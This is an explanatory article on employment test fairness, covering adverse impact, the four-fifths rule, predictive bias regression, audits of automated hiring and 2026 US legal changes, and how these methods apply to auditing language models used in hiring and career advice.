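# What employment test fairness research teaches about auditing AI systems

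## Employment tests, groups and outcomes: the terms and a worked example

Employment test fairness is the study of whether the procedures employers use to choose among applicants treat different groups fairly. The field took shape in the United States in the 1960s. Psychologists and statisticians did most of the research, while courts and regulators raised many of the questions. A *selection procedure* is anything that helps decide who gets a job, a promotion or a place in the next round, such as a written test, an interview, a résumé screen or a computer-generated score. Machine learning researchers took up closely related problems around 2011. Anyone who audits a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers written instructions, now faces these problems too. Employers use LLMs to screen applications, and job seekers ask them for advice.

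Employment test fairness research and AI auditing both start with a procedure that gives one group worse results than another. Someone then has to determine whether that is unfair, and the gap alone does not settle the question. Suppose a typing test passes fewer applicants from one group. The test may understate how well members of that group type. It may also accurately record a difference caused by unequal schooling, in which case the complaint is partly about the schools and partly about the employer's decision to require fast typing at all. Each diagnosis calls for different evidence, and much of the research on employment tests has tried to specify that evidence.

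### Why the research began

The immediate cause was *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the statute that created the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under the EEOC's text of the statute, an employer may not refuse to hire anyone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers also may not classify applicants in ways that would tend to deprive people of opportunities on those grounds. Section 703(h), however, lets an employer act on the results of a professionally developed ability test, provided that the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Congress did not specify how to tell whether a test met this condition.

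A dispute in Illinois from the same year shows how little guidance there was on judging whether a test was fair. An examiner for the state's Fair Employment Practices Commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of inequalities in applicants' backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court then found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on the test's fairness. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history for machine-learning readers, includes the case and places the most intense period of research between 1966 and 1976. At the start of that period, the psychologist Robert Guion wrote that illegal discrimination was largely an ethical matter, but that meeting the ethical responsibility "begins with technical competence". By the end of it, the *Journal of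 Educational Measurement* had devoted a whole issue to rival definitions of fairness.

### Scores, criteria and errors

Most of the mathematics uses four variables. *R* is the score that a test or model gives a person. *Y* is the *criterion*, the later outcome the score is meant to predict, such as job performance. *A* is the group the person belongs to, and *D* is the decision. Most of the literature uses the simplest case, in which *Y* and *D* each have two values. *Y* is 1 if the person would succeed in the job and 0 if they would not. *D* is 1 if the employer selects the person, usually because *R* reaches a cutoff, and 0 if the employer rejects them.

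Crossing decision with outcome gives four kinds of case. A true positive is a selected applicant who succeeds, and a false positive is a selected applicant who fails. A false negative is a rejected applicant who would have succeeded. A true negative is a rejected applicant who would have failed. Fairness research then compares rates across groups, and five of them recur. The vertical bar reads "among people with":

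- The **base rate**, P(*Y* = 1 | *A*), is the share of a group that would succeed.
- The **selection rate**, P(*D* = 1 | *A*), is the share of a group that the employer selects.
- The **true positive rate**, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A*), is the share selected among those who would succeed.
- The **false positive rate**, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A*), is the share selected among those who would fail.
- The **positive predictive value**, P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A*), is the share who succeed among those selected.

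The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. Their denominators differ, and each reflects a different point of view. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, associates rates that start from the outcome, such as the true positive rate, with the people being evaluated, because an applicant who could do the job wants to know how likely such applicants are to get it. Rates that start from the decision, such as the positive predictive value, suit the employer, who knows the score when hiring but not yet the outcome.

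### Two groups, one cutoff

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for the same job, and the employer selects everyone who reaches a single cutoff on a test. In group 1, 600 applicants would succeed in the job if hired. The employer selects 600 people from this group, of whom 450 succeed. In group 2, 400 applicants would succeed, and the employer selects 320, of whom 240 succeed.

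| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True positives (selected, succeed) | 450 | 240 |
| False positives (selected, fail) | 150 | 80 |
| False negatives (rejected, would have succeeded) | 150 | 160 |
| True negatives (rejected, would have failed) | 250 | 520 |
| Base rate | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Selection rate | 600/1,000 = 60% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate | 450/600 = 75% | 240/400 = 60% |
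| False positive rate | 150/400 = 37.5% | 80/600 = 13.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 450/600 = 75% | 240/320 = 75% |

(Group 1 shows 75% twice only because the test happens to select as many people as would succeed. The two rates divide 450 by different sets of 600 people.)

In both groups, three in four of the people hired do well, so an employer who looks only at them sees no difference between the groups. But among applicants who could do the job, the test rejects 40% of those in group 2 and 25% of those in group 1. Applicants who would fail are also more likely to be hired if they are in group 1, where more than a third of them get the job. Group 2's selection rate is 53% of group 1's, well below the four-fifths that US agencies use as a rule of thumb.

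The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in selection. If the test had passed group 2's applicants at group 1's rates (75% of those who would succeed and 37.5% of those who would fail), it would have selected 300 + 225 = 525 of them. It selected 320. Most of the shortfall against group 1's 600 therefore comes from the test passing group 2's applicants at lower rates than group 1's applicants with the same eventual outcome. We can't tell from the table whether the test understates group 2's ability. A test that measures everyone equally well could produce the same pattern if more of group 2's successful applicants would only just succeed, because an imperfect test misses borderline cases more often than strong ones.

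No real employer has the full table. The employer in this example would know the outcomes of the 920 people it hired, but not that 310 of the 1,080 it rejected would have done well. It could calculate the selection rates and the positive predictive values, but nothing else on the list. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the same gap in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Analysts can extrapolate from the people whose outcomes they see, or assume that past decision-makers rejected only those who would have failed. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

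The recorded outcome can be wrong. If supervisors underrate workers from group 2, some true positives will appear in the records as false positives, and every rate that depends on *Y* will change. The psychologist Robert Thorndike complained in 1971 that earlier discussions of fairness had treated the available criterion as "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Auditors of AI systems make the same assumption when they treat past hiring decisions or performance ratings as the truth.

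### Where the language model stands

In the example, a test scores people and an employer acts on the score. An LLM can take the test's place, but people also use and study LLMs in other arrangements. Whether a method from employment testing transfers to LLMs depends a good deal on the arrangement.

The terms fit most closely when the model acts as a *rater*, reading an application and returning a score or a verdict. *R* and *D* then have their usual meaning, and *Y* exists at least in principle. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven LLMs write cover letters for ten job descriptions, with fifty candidates for each job, and had nine LLMs accept or reject them. The evaluators agreed on a fairly consistent ranking of the writing models, whatever the candidate's qualifications, and they favoured letters they had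 written themselves. The "group" here is the applicants who used a particular writing tool, which no discrimination law protects, but the arithmetic is the same as for race or sex. This kind of experiment yields *A* and *D* but no *Y*, because nobody goes on to do the job, so it can be used to compare selection rates but not to find how many good workers each evaluator would have missed.

According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not find that the claims are true.

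The comparison with employment tests fits less well when the model is an *assistant*, because it serves users from different groups and selects none of them. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined career advice and found recommendations that were plausible individually but differed systematically between otherwise identical users. When the models had no information about a user's family role, they inferred work preferences from demographic cues. A slightly lower suggested starting salary would matter more than it seems, because later percentage raises build on it. But career advice has no cutoff or rejected applicants, and often no single right answer against which to count errors. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) shows this difficulty in an audit of two older models, GPT-4 and LLaMA. Neither denied career advice to users of any identity, so comparing refusal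 rates would have found no difference, but the quality of the interaction still varied with the user's identity.

Some assistant tasks do have right answers, and the older tools still apply to them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models on factual questions and found worse performance for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. An auditor can compute an error rate for each of those groups much as an employer would for applicants, though here the service makes the errors and the user bears the consequences.

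In the remaining arrangement, the model is the *test-taker* and the test is a bias benchmark, a fixed set of questions meant to reveal prejudice. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering is widely used. A sample item in the UK AI Security Institute's *BBQ*, the institute's guide to running the benchmark, describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab by phone, then asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the text does not say, so a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. According to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*, a page with results for 81 models, evaluators ask each question twice, first without the fact that would decide the answer and then with it. Without the second version, a model could score perfectly by always declining to answer.

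In this case, the model takes the test instead of an applicant, and the social groups appear in the questions rather than among the test takers. The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The natural criterion would be how the model later treats real people, and a high score is useful evidence of fairness only if it predicts that treatment. The Stanford page marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. But it is still in use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on it.

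### What machine learning rediscovered

Hutchinson and Mitchell found that machine-learning researchers had independently arrived at many of the fairness criteria from the 1960s and 1970s. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a selection procedure should have the same true positive rate in every group. Computer scientists introduced an identical condition in 2016 and called it "equality of opportunity". Also in 1973, Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, a requirement that positive predictive values be equal across groups, which later reappeared in machine learning as "predictive parity". The worked example above meets the condition Linn described but not Cole's.

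The two fields overlap because a test question corresponds to an input feature of a statistical model, and adding up a test score, perhaps with weights, is a simple linear model. Much of the mathematics is therefore directly comparable, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out. The correspondence is looser for an LLM that reads a whole résumé as running text, because it has no short list of questions whose weights an auditor could inspect. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), an article for the Psychometric Society, compares the fields from the perspective of testing. They are most similar at the last step, where a score becomes a decision. Testing specialists also study the earlier steps: which questions go into a test, under what conditions people take it, and whether the resulting score means the same thing for everyone.

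Work on formal definitions largely stopped after 1976. Researchers had come to see that the competing criteria expressed different values, and that they could not use statistics to choose between them. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky reviewed some thirty years of research and concluded that it had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

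## Adverse impact: comparing selection rates between groups

Without a settled definition of fairness, US courts and regulators started by comparing the share of each group that employers selected. A procedure has *adverse impact* if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than the group selected most often. Under US law, the employer must then justify the procedure, but adverse impact alone does not make the procedure illegal.

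### Griggs and the Uniform Guidelines

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power had openly confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to its lowest-paid department. By the time the Civil Rights Act outlawed that, entry to the better departments depended on a high school diploma or standard aptitude tests. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff did not have to prove it, because Title VII of the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only if it was related to job performance, and Duke Power had no evidence that its requirements were.

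The Court did not specify how large a gap had to be. Its evidence included census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Those figures describe the state's population rather than Duke Power's applicants.

In 1978, four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines treat using a procedure that has an adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence that the scores relate to the job. Under the *four-fifths rule*, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

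Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explained in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, and selection rates are evidence for this step only. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

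### The ratio and the significance test

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For the two groups of 1,000 in the earlier worked example, it is 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.53. The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so analysts usually add a test of whether chance could explain the gap. The two-proportion *z*-test first pools the groups to get an overall selection rate *p*, here (600 + 320) / 2,000 = 0.46. It then divides the difference between the two rates by the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if both groups really had the same rate:

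*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*z* = 0.28 / √(0.46 × 0.54 × 0.002) = 12.6

Here *s* is a group's selection rate and *n* is its number of applicants. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when *z* is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. Values that extreme would occur about 5% of the time if the underlying rates were equal. A value of 12.6 practically rules out chance.

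The two checks agree in this case. They disagree when samples are very small or very large:

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 60% and 32% | 0.53 | 12.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 4.5 | No | Yes |

In the first row, one more hire from the second group would bring the ratio up to exactly 0.8. The four-fifths rule is unstable in groups this small. If everyone in two groups of ten has a 50% chance of selection, the rule will still raise a false alarm about 56% of the time. In the last row, the *z*-test detects a real difference of one percentage point, which few people would call substantial.

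Requiring both a low ratio and a significant *z* removes most of these false alarms, but it makes severe bias at a small employer hard to detect. If an employer selects six of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.33 and *z* is only 1.8.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that group 2's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that passes 90% of group 1 will pass about 78% of group 2, for a ratio of 0.87. A cutoff that passes 50% of group 1 gives a ratio of 0.62, and one that passes 10% gives 0.37. Only the cutoff differs between these cases; the test and the applicants are the same. The ratio therefore applies only at the cutoff used to calculate it. An audit that reports the ratio without the cutoff is incomplete, and an employer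 that raises the cutoff next year will need a new ratio.

### Why a balanced final result does not excuse a biased stage

Most hiring has several stages, and the ratio of selection rates can differ between them. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state considered employees for permanent promotion to supervisor only if they passed a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the original Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. It argued that nobody had a claim because these final rates, the "bottom line", favoured Black candidates.

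The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that a candidate eliminated by an unjustified test gains nothing when the employer promotes someone else of the same race. The dissenters replied that a disparate-impact claim is by nature about groups. They argued that if a plaintiff may use group figures to prove discrimination, an employer should be able to use them in response.

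The 1978 guidelines had been more lenient. Under them, the agencies would usually not examine each component of a selection process if the overall result was balanced. After *Teal*, the agencies could still use this policy to decide which employers to pursue, but employers could not use a balanced overall result as a defence in court. The ruling matters for automated screening because software often makes the first cut. Recruiters may later even out the totals by favouring the under-selected group, but they cannot help applicants the software has already rejected.

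### One vendor, 1,746 positions

Outsiders rarely get the data to compute these statistics for automated hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records obtained from pymetrics, a vendor of screening software. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

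The pymetrics models are gameplay classifiers, not LLMs. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation. The employer makes the final choice, but Bommasani and colleagues count applicants without a recommendation as rejected, because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

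With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White candidates, 56.8% from Hispanic, 53.3% from Asian and 52.5% from Black candidates. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths, and the vendor's own researchers had reached the same conclusion earlier. (With this many applications, the gap between Black and White candidates is also hugely significant, with *z* above 30. The pooled data are a real case of the table's last row.)

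Bommasani and colleagues argue against pooling results across jobs, since the federal guidelines apply to each job. If a vendor's software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, men and women could still have equal selection rates overall. They tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

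That left 772 positions to test for Black applicants, and 136 of them (17.6%) met both conditions. But hundreds of tests at the 5% level will produce some significant results by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the positions flagged are false alarms. After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The rate was 5.3% for Asian applicants and below 1% for Hispanic and White applicants.

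The flagged positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If Black candidates had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. For Asian candidates, the number is 29,320.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that no single position has. Suppose one position selects 80% of every group and another selects 20%. If group 1 sends four-fifths of its applications to the first position and group 2 sends four-fifths to the second, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, though neither position treats the groups differently. An auditor who looks at each position separately avoids both errors but has smaller samples to work with.

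An important weakness of the study is that about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they could not identify some affected applicants and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. That is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, but less certain for the ratios, which could be too high or too low if people who state their race perform differently from those who do not. The applicants also came from around the world, with London the most common city, so US law may not cover some of the positions even though the researchers used a US standard.

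The vendor tries to remove group differences from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the training process for seven models included a constraint against adverse impact. We cannot tell from the records why gaps appeared anyway. One plausible reason is that a model balanced on one sample may not stay balanced on later applicants. Whatever the cause, checking models before deployment did not remove the need to count real outcomes.

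The researchers could also use the records to follow individuals from one employer to another. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Some of this would happen by chance, so the researchers calculated how often to expect it if each position's decision were independent of the others. The observed rate was higher, however many positions people had applied to. One reason is that the vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep evaluating the same performance. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

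In a simulation, they then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants who applied within a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the work, so some repeated rejections may reflect poor fit. An impact ratio would not detect repeated rejection, because a vendor could reject the same people everywhere while selecting every racial group at the same rate.

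### New York City's required audits

New York City made the impact ratio compulsory with Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

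The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone who sues. The audits do not cover age or disability, and auditors do not have to examine whether the scores predict anything about work.

Employers may also rely on data that a vendor has collected from several clients. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's official example appears to merge all of these data before computing the ratios. That method would have produced the reassuring pooled figures for pymetrics and missed the 82 positions.

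Few employers appear to comply. In early 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their study *Null Compliance* and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough role to be covered. The state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The published audits are a poor guide to automated hiring in the city, because employers with unfavourable results have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

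### US law in late 2026

Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies in 2025 to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that gave the impact ratio its legal force. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC has stopped pursuing such claims. On June 4, 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic appointee, objected that employers are increasingly using AI tools that can carry biases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

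Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose likely intentional discrimination. Selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

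Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion* (2026) describes. They pointed out that Title VII has since 1964 prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They also objected that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. In their view, the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. The former officials have the stronger textual case on the burden of proof, because the 1991 amendment requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is.

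The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. This is plausible under the raw four-fifths rule in small samples, where chance alone produces violations. The pymetrics data offer less support. Even before the correction for multiple tests, fewer than one position in five showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and the share was lower for the other groups. However, those models had been debiased, and conventional tests may produce larger gaps.

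The opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII is unchanged. Husch Blackwell advises employers that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. The guidelines are less secure than the statute. OPM, the federal personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes them from the regulations for federal hiring but keeps the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the rule took effect on July 31.

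The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the guidelines for private employers, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the latest reported step, in which the rescission went to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December. Rescission would remove the official method for defending a procedure, but employers would remain liable under the statute, and courts might keep using the guidelines' principles.

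The EEOC also plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. This change may matter more to auditors, because they cannot compute an impact ratio without applicant records. In a separate proposal in July, the EEOC (2026) sought to end annual reports on the make-up of large employers' workforces, on the preliminary view that the reports are inconsistent with equal opportunity law. Auditors cannot calculate selection rates from these reports, which do not count rejected applicants.

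Some states are moving the other way. Colorado will require employers to report workforce data from July 2027 even if the federal reports end, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. California's civil rights rules have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

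Private litigation also continues, most prominently in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's software. In 2024 the judge allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action for age discrimination, and the June 2026 ruling on class claims widened the case to race and sex. The age claims rest on a different statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion.

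The choice between pooled and separate figures could matter a lot when the plaintiffs try to prove a disparity, because the software serves many employers with different jobs and settings.

### Applying the ratio to language models

The impact ratio suits an LLM that screens real applicants because the employer knows whom the model passed and the calculation does not depend on how the model works. The auditor should calculate the ratio for each position, at the stage where the model acts. A new prompt, cutoff or model version can change who passes, so the auditor should not rely on results from before the change. The main practical obstacle, as in the pymetrics data, is that employers often do not know applicants' race, and guessing it from names introduces errors.

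The ratio means much less when researchers test a model on résumés they invented. Adverse impact concerns the people who actually apply, whereas an invented pool has whatever mix of qualifications its designer chose. The designer also sets the cutoff, which can move the ratio from 0.87 to 0.37 without any change in the scores. Testing for significance doesn't help, because a researcher can easily generate another 100,000 résumés until a trivial gap is significant on the *z*-test.

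If the invented résumés are identical except for the name, comparing selection rates shows whether the model reacts to the name. But a model that selects each group at the same rate in this test could still have an adverse impact on real applicants. For example, it might penalise gaps in employment, which could be more common in one group than in another.

Even with real applicants and complete records, the ratio of selection rates cannot show whether a gap between groups is justified, because selection rates do not measure how well people do the job.

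## Predictive bias: whether a score forecasts performance equally well in each group

An employer that records how its recruits perform can check whether people with the same score performed equally well in every group. If they did not, the score has *predictive bias*, which psychologists also call differential prediction. This means that a single prediction rule for all groups systematically overestimates or underestimates performance in at least one of them.

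### Cleary's definition

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave predictive bias its standard definition in *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), a report on the SAT, the American college admissions test, that became a journal article in 1968. Cleary called a test biased for a subgroup if there are "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for its members. A test *overpredicts* a group's performance if its members do worse than predicted and *underpredicts* it if they do better. Cleary thought "unfair" fitted underprediction best.

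Cleary compared SAT scores with the later grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. Records of students' race were scarce, and Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Cleary pieced them together from an admissions office, class photographs and a list kept by the NAACP. At two eastern colleges, the lines relating scores to grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, in the southwest, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Cleary warned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion.

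### The regression test

Analysts now usually test for predictive bias with one equation:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*A* + *b*₃*RA* + *e*

*Y* is performance, *R* is the score, and *e* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. *A* is 0 for members of group 1 and 1 for members of group 2. For group 1, the *b*₂ and *b*₃ terms are zero, so the line is *b*₀ + *b*₁*R*. For group 2, the line is (*b*₀ + *b*₂) + (*b*₁ + *b*₃)*R*. A nonzero *b*₂ means the lines have different intercepts, which are the predicted performance at a score of zero. A nonzero *b*₃ means they have different slopes, so an extra point on the test goes with a larger gain in performance for one group than for the other.

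*Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes the usual procedure. The analyst fits the equation with the score alone and then with all the terms. If the full version explains significantly more of the variation in performance, the test has predictive bias. To find out whether the groups differ in slope or intercept, the analyst fits an intermediate version with *R* and *A* but not *RA*. Comparing this version with the full one tests for slope differences, and comparing it with the score-only one tests for intercept differences.

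Suppose that a test and a performance rating both run from 0 to 100. Two groups of equal size both average 60 on the test, with the same spread. An employer that ignores group membership will fit a common line midway between the two groups' own lines:

| | Group 1's line | Group 2's line | Common line | Error for group 2 at 40 | At 60 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different intercepts | 30 + 0.5*R* | 24 + 0.5*R* | 27 + 0.5*R* | 3 too high | 3 too high | 3 too high |
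| Different slopes | 30 + 0.5*R* | 45 + 0.25*R* | 37.5 + 0.375*R* | 2.5 too low | 0 | 2.5 too high |

The errors for group 1 are the same size in the opposite direction. In the first row, the common line overpredicts everyone in group 2 by 3 points and underpredicts everyone in group 1 by 3. If the employer wants people with a predicted rating of at least 57, it will set the cutoff at a score of 60. But group 1 applicants average 57 at a score of 54, so the employer turns away those scoring between 54 and 60, who would typically meet its standard. Group 2 applicants do not average 57 until they score 66.

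In the second row, the common line underpredicts performance for low scorers in group 2 and overpredicts it for high scorers. Its average error is zero for each group, so an analyst who checked only the averages would miss the problem. The coefficient *b*₂ is the gap between the groups at a score of zero, which hardly anyone gets, so its value of +15 can be misread as a large overall advantage for group 2. The analyst should calculate the gap, *b*₂ + *b*₃*R*, at the scores where the employer makes decisions.

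### Gaps in average scores and in correlations

Both groups in the table have the same average score, so a test can have predictive bias without a gap in scores. If group 2 instead averages 10 points lower on the test and 5 points lower in performance, both groups can lie on the line 30 + 0.5*R*. Equal scores then predict equal performance, so the test has no predictive bias despite the gap, although the employer's impact ratio may be low.

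Predictive bias also differs from a gap in correlations, which psychologists call differential validity. A correlation measures how closely people cluster around a line, and it depends partly on how widely their scores vary. Suppose one line with a slope of 0.5 fits both groups, and performance varies around that line with a standard deviation of 8.7 points in each. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 in group 1 and 6 in group 2, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.33. The test has no predictive bias, though it is less useful for ranking people within group 2.

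In practice, correlations do differ between groups. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests* (Berry, Clark and McClure, 2011) pooled studies from civilian employment, college admissions and the military. The average correlation between cognitive test scores and performance was 0.33 for both White test-takers (about 904,000 people) and Asian test-takers (about 81,000), 0.30 for Hispanic test-takers (about 51,000) and 0.24 for Black test-takers (about 112,000). The gap between Black and White test-takers was largest in the military studies. On average, a cognitive test therefore gives an employer less information about Black applicants than about White applicants, but the correlations alone cannot show whether its predictions for Black applicants are too high or too low.

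### The employment evidence

Early comparisons of Black and white workers, in jobs such as toll collector and keypunch operator, often produced different regression lines for the two groups. But validation studies of that period were small. Aguinis and colleagues cite a review of 406 studies published between 1954 and 1969, in which the median sample was 68 people.

Much larger samples came from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used for decades. Rotundo and Sackett (1999) analysed test scores and supervisors' ratings that the service had collected between 1972 and 1987. They compared 17,020 White workers with 1,212 Black workers in one analysis and with 6,296 in another, and found no evidence that the slopes differed. The correlations between scores and ratings were low in every group, at 0.15 for White workers and 0.10 and 0.14 for the two Black samples.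 The slope for the larger Black sample works out at 0.16, the same as for White workers. Its correlation is slightly lower because its scores were less spread out.

By 2003, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology had stated the consensus on cognitive tests in its official principles. Slope differences between groups were rare. Intercept differences were fairly common, and typically meant that the tests overpredicted minority groups' performance. Under Cleary's definition, a test that overpredicts Black applicants' performance is biased in their favour, even though using it lowers the share of Black applicants an employer selects.

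### The challenge to the standard test

Aguinis and colleagues doubted that the regression could support this consensus. They simulated samples of workers, setting the true amount of bias themselves, and ran the standard regression on each sample. They drew 5,000 samples for each of 3,185,000 combinations of conditions, including sample size, the minority group's share of the sample, the accuracy of the employment test and performance ratings, and how many low scorers the employer had already screened out.

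When the slopes differed, the statistical test detected the difference only 56% of the time on average, and the estimated effect was about 16% of its true size. Estimated intercept effects were 69% too large. When neither kind of bias existed, the statistical test still found an intercept difference in 9% of samples instead of the intended 5%, because an imperfectly reliable employment test combined with a gap in average scores can create one. The standard method therefore tends to miss slope differences and exaggerate intercept differences, which matches the pattern psychologists had reported for forty years.

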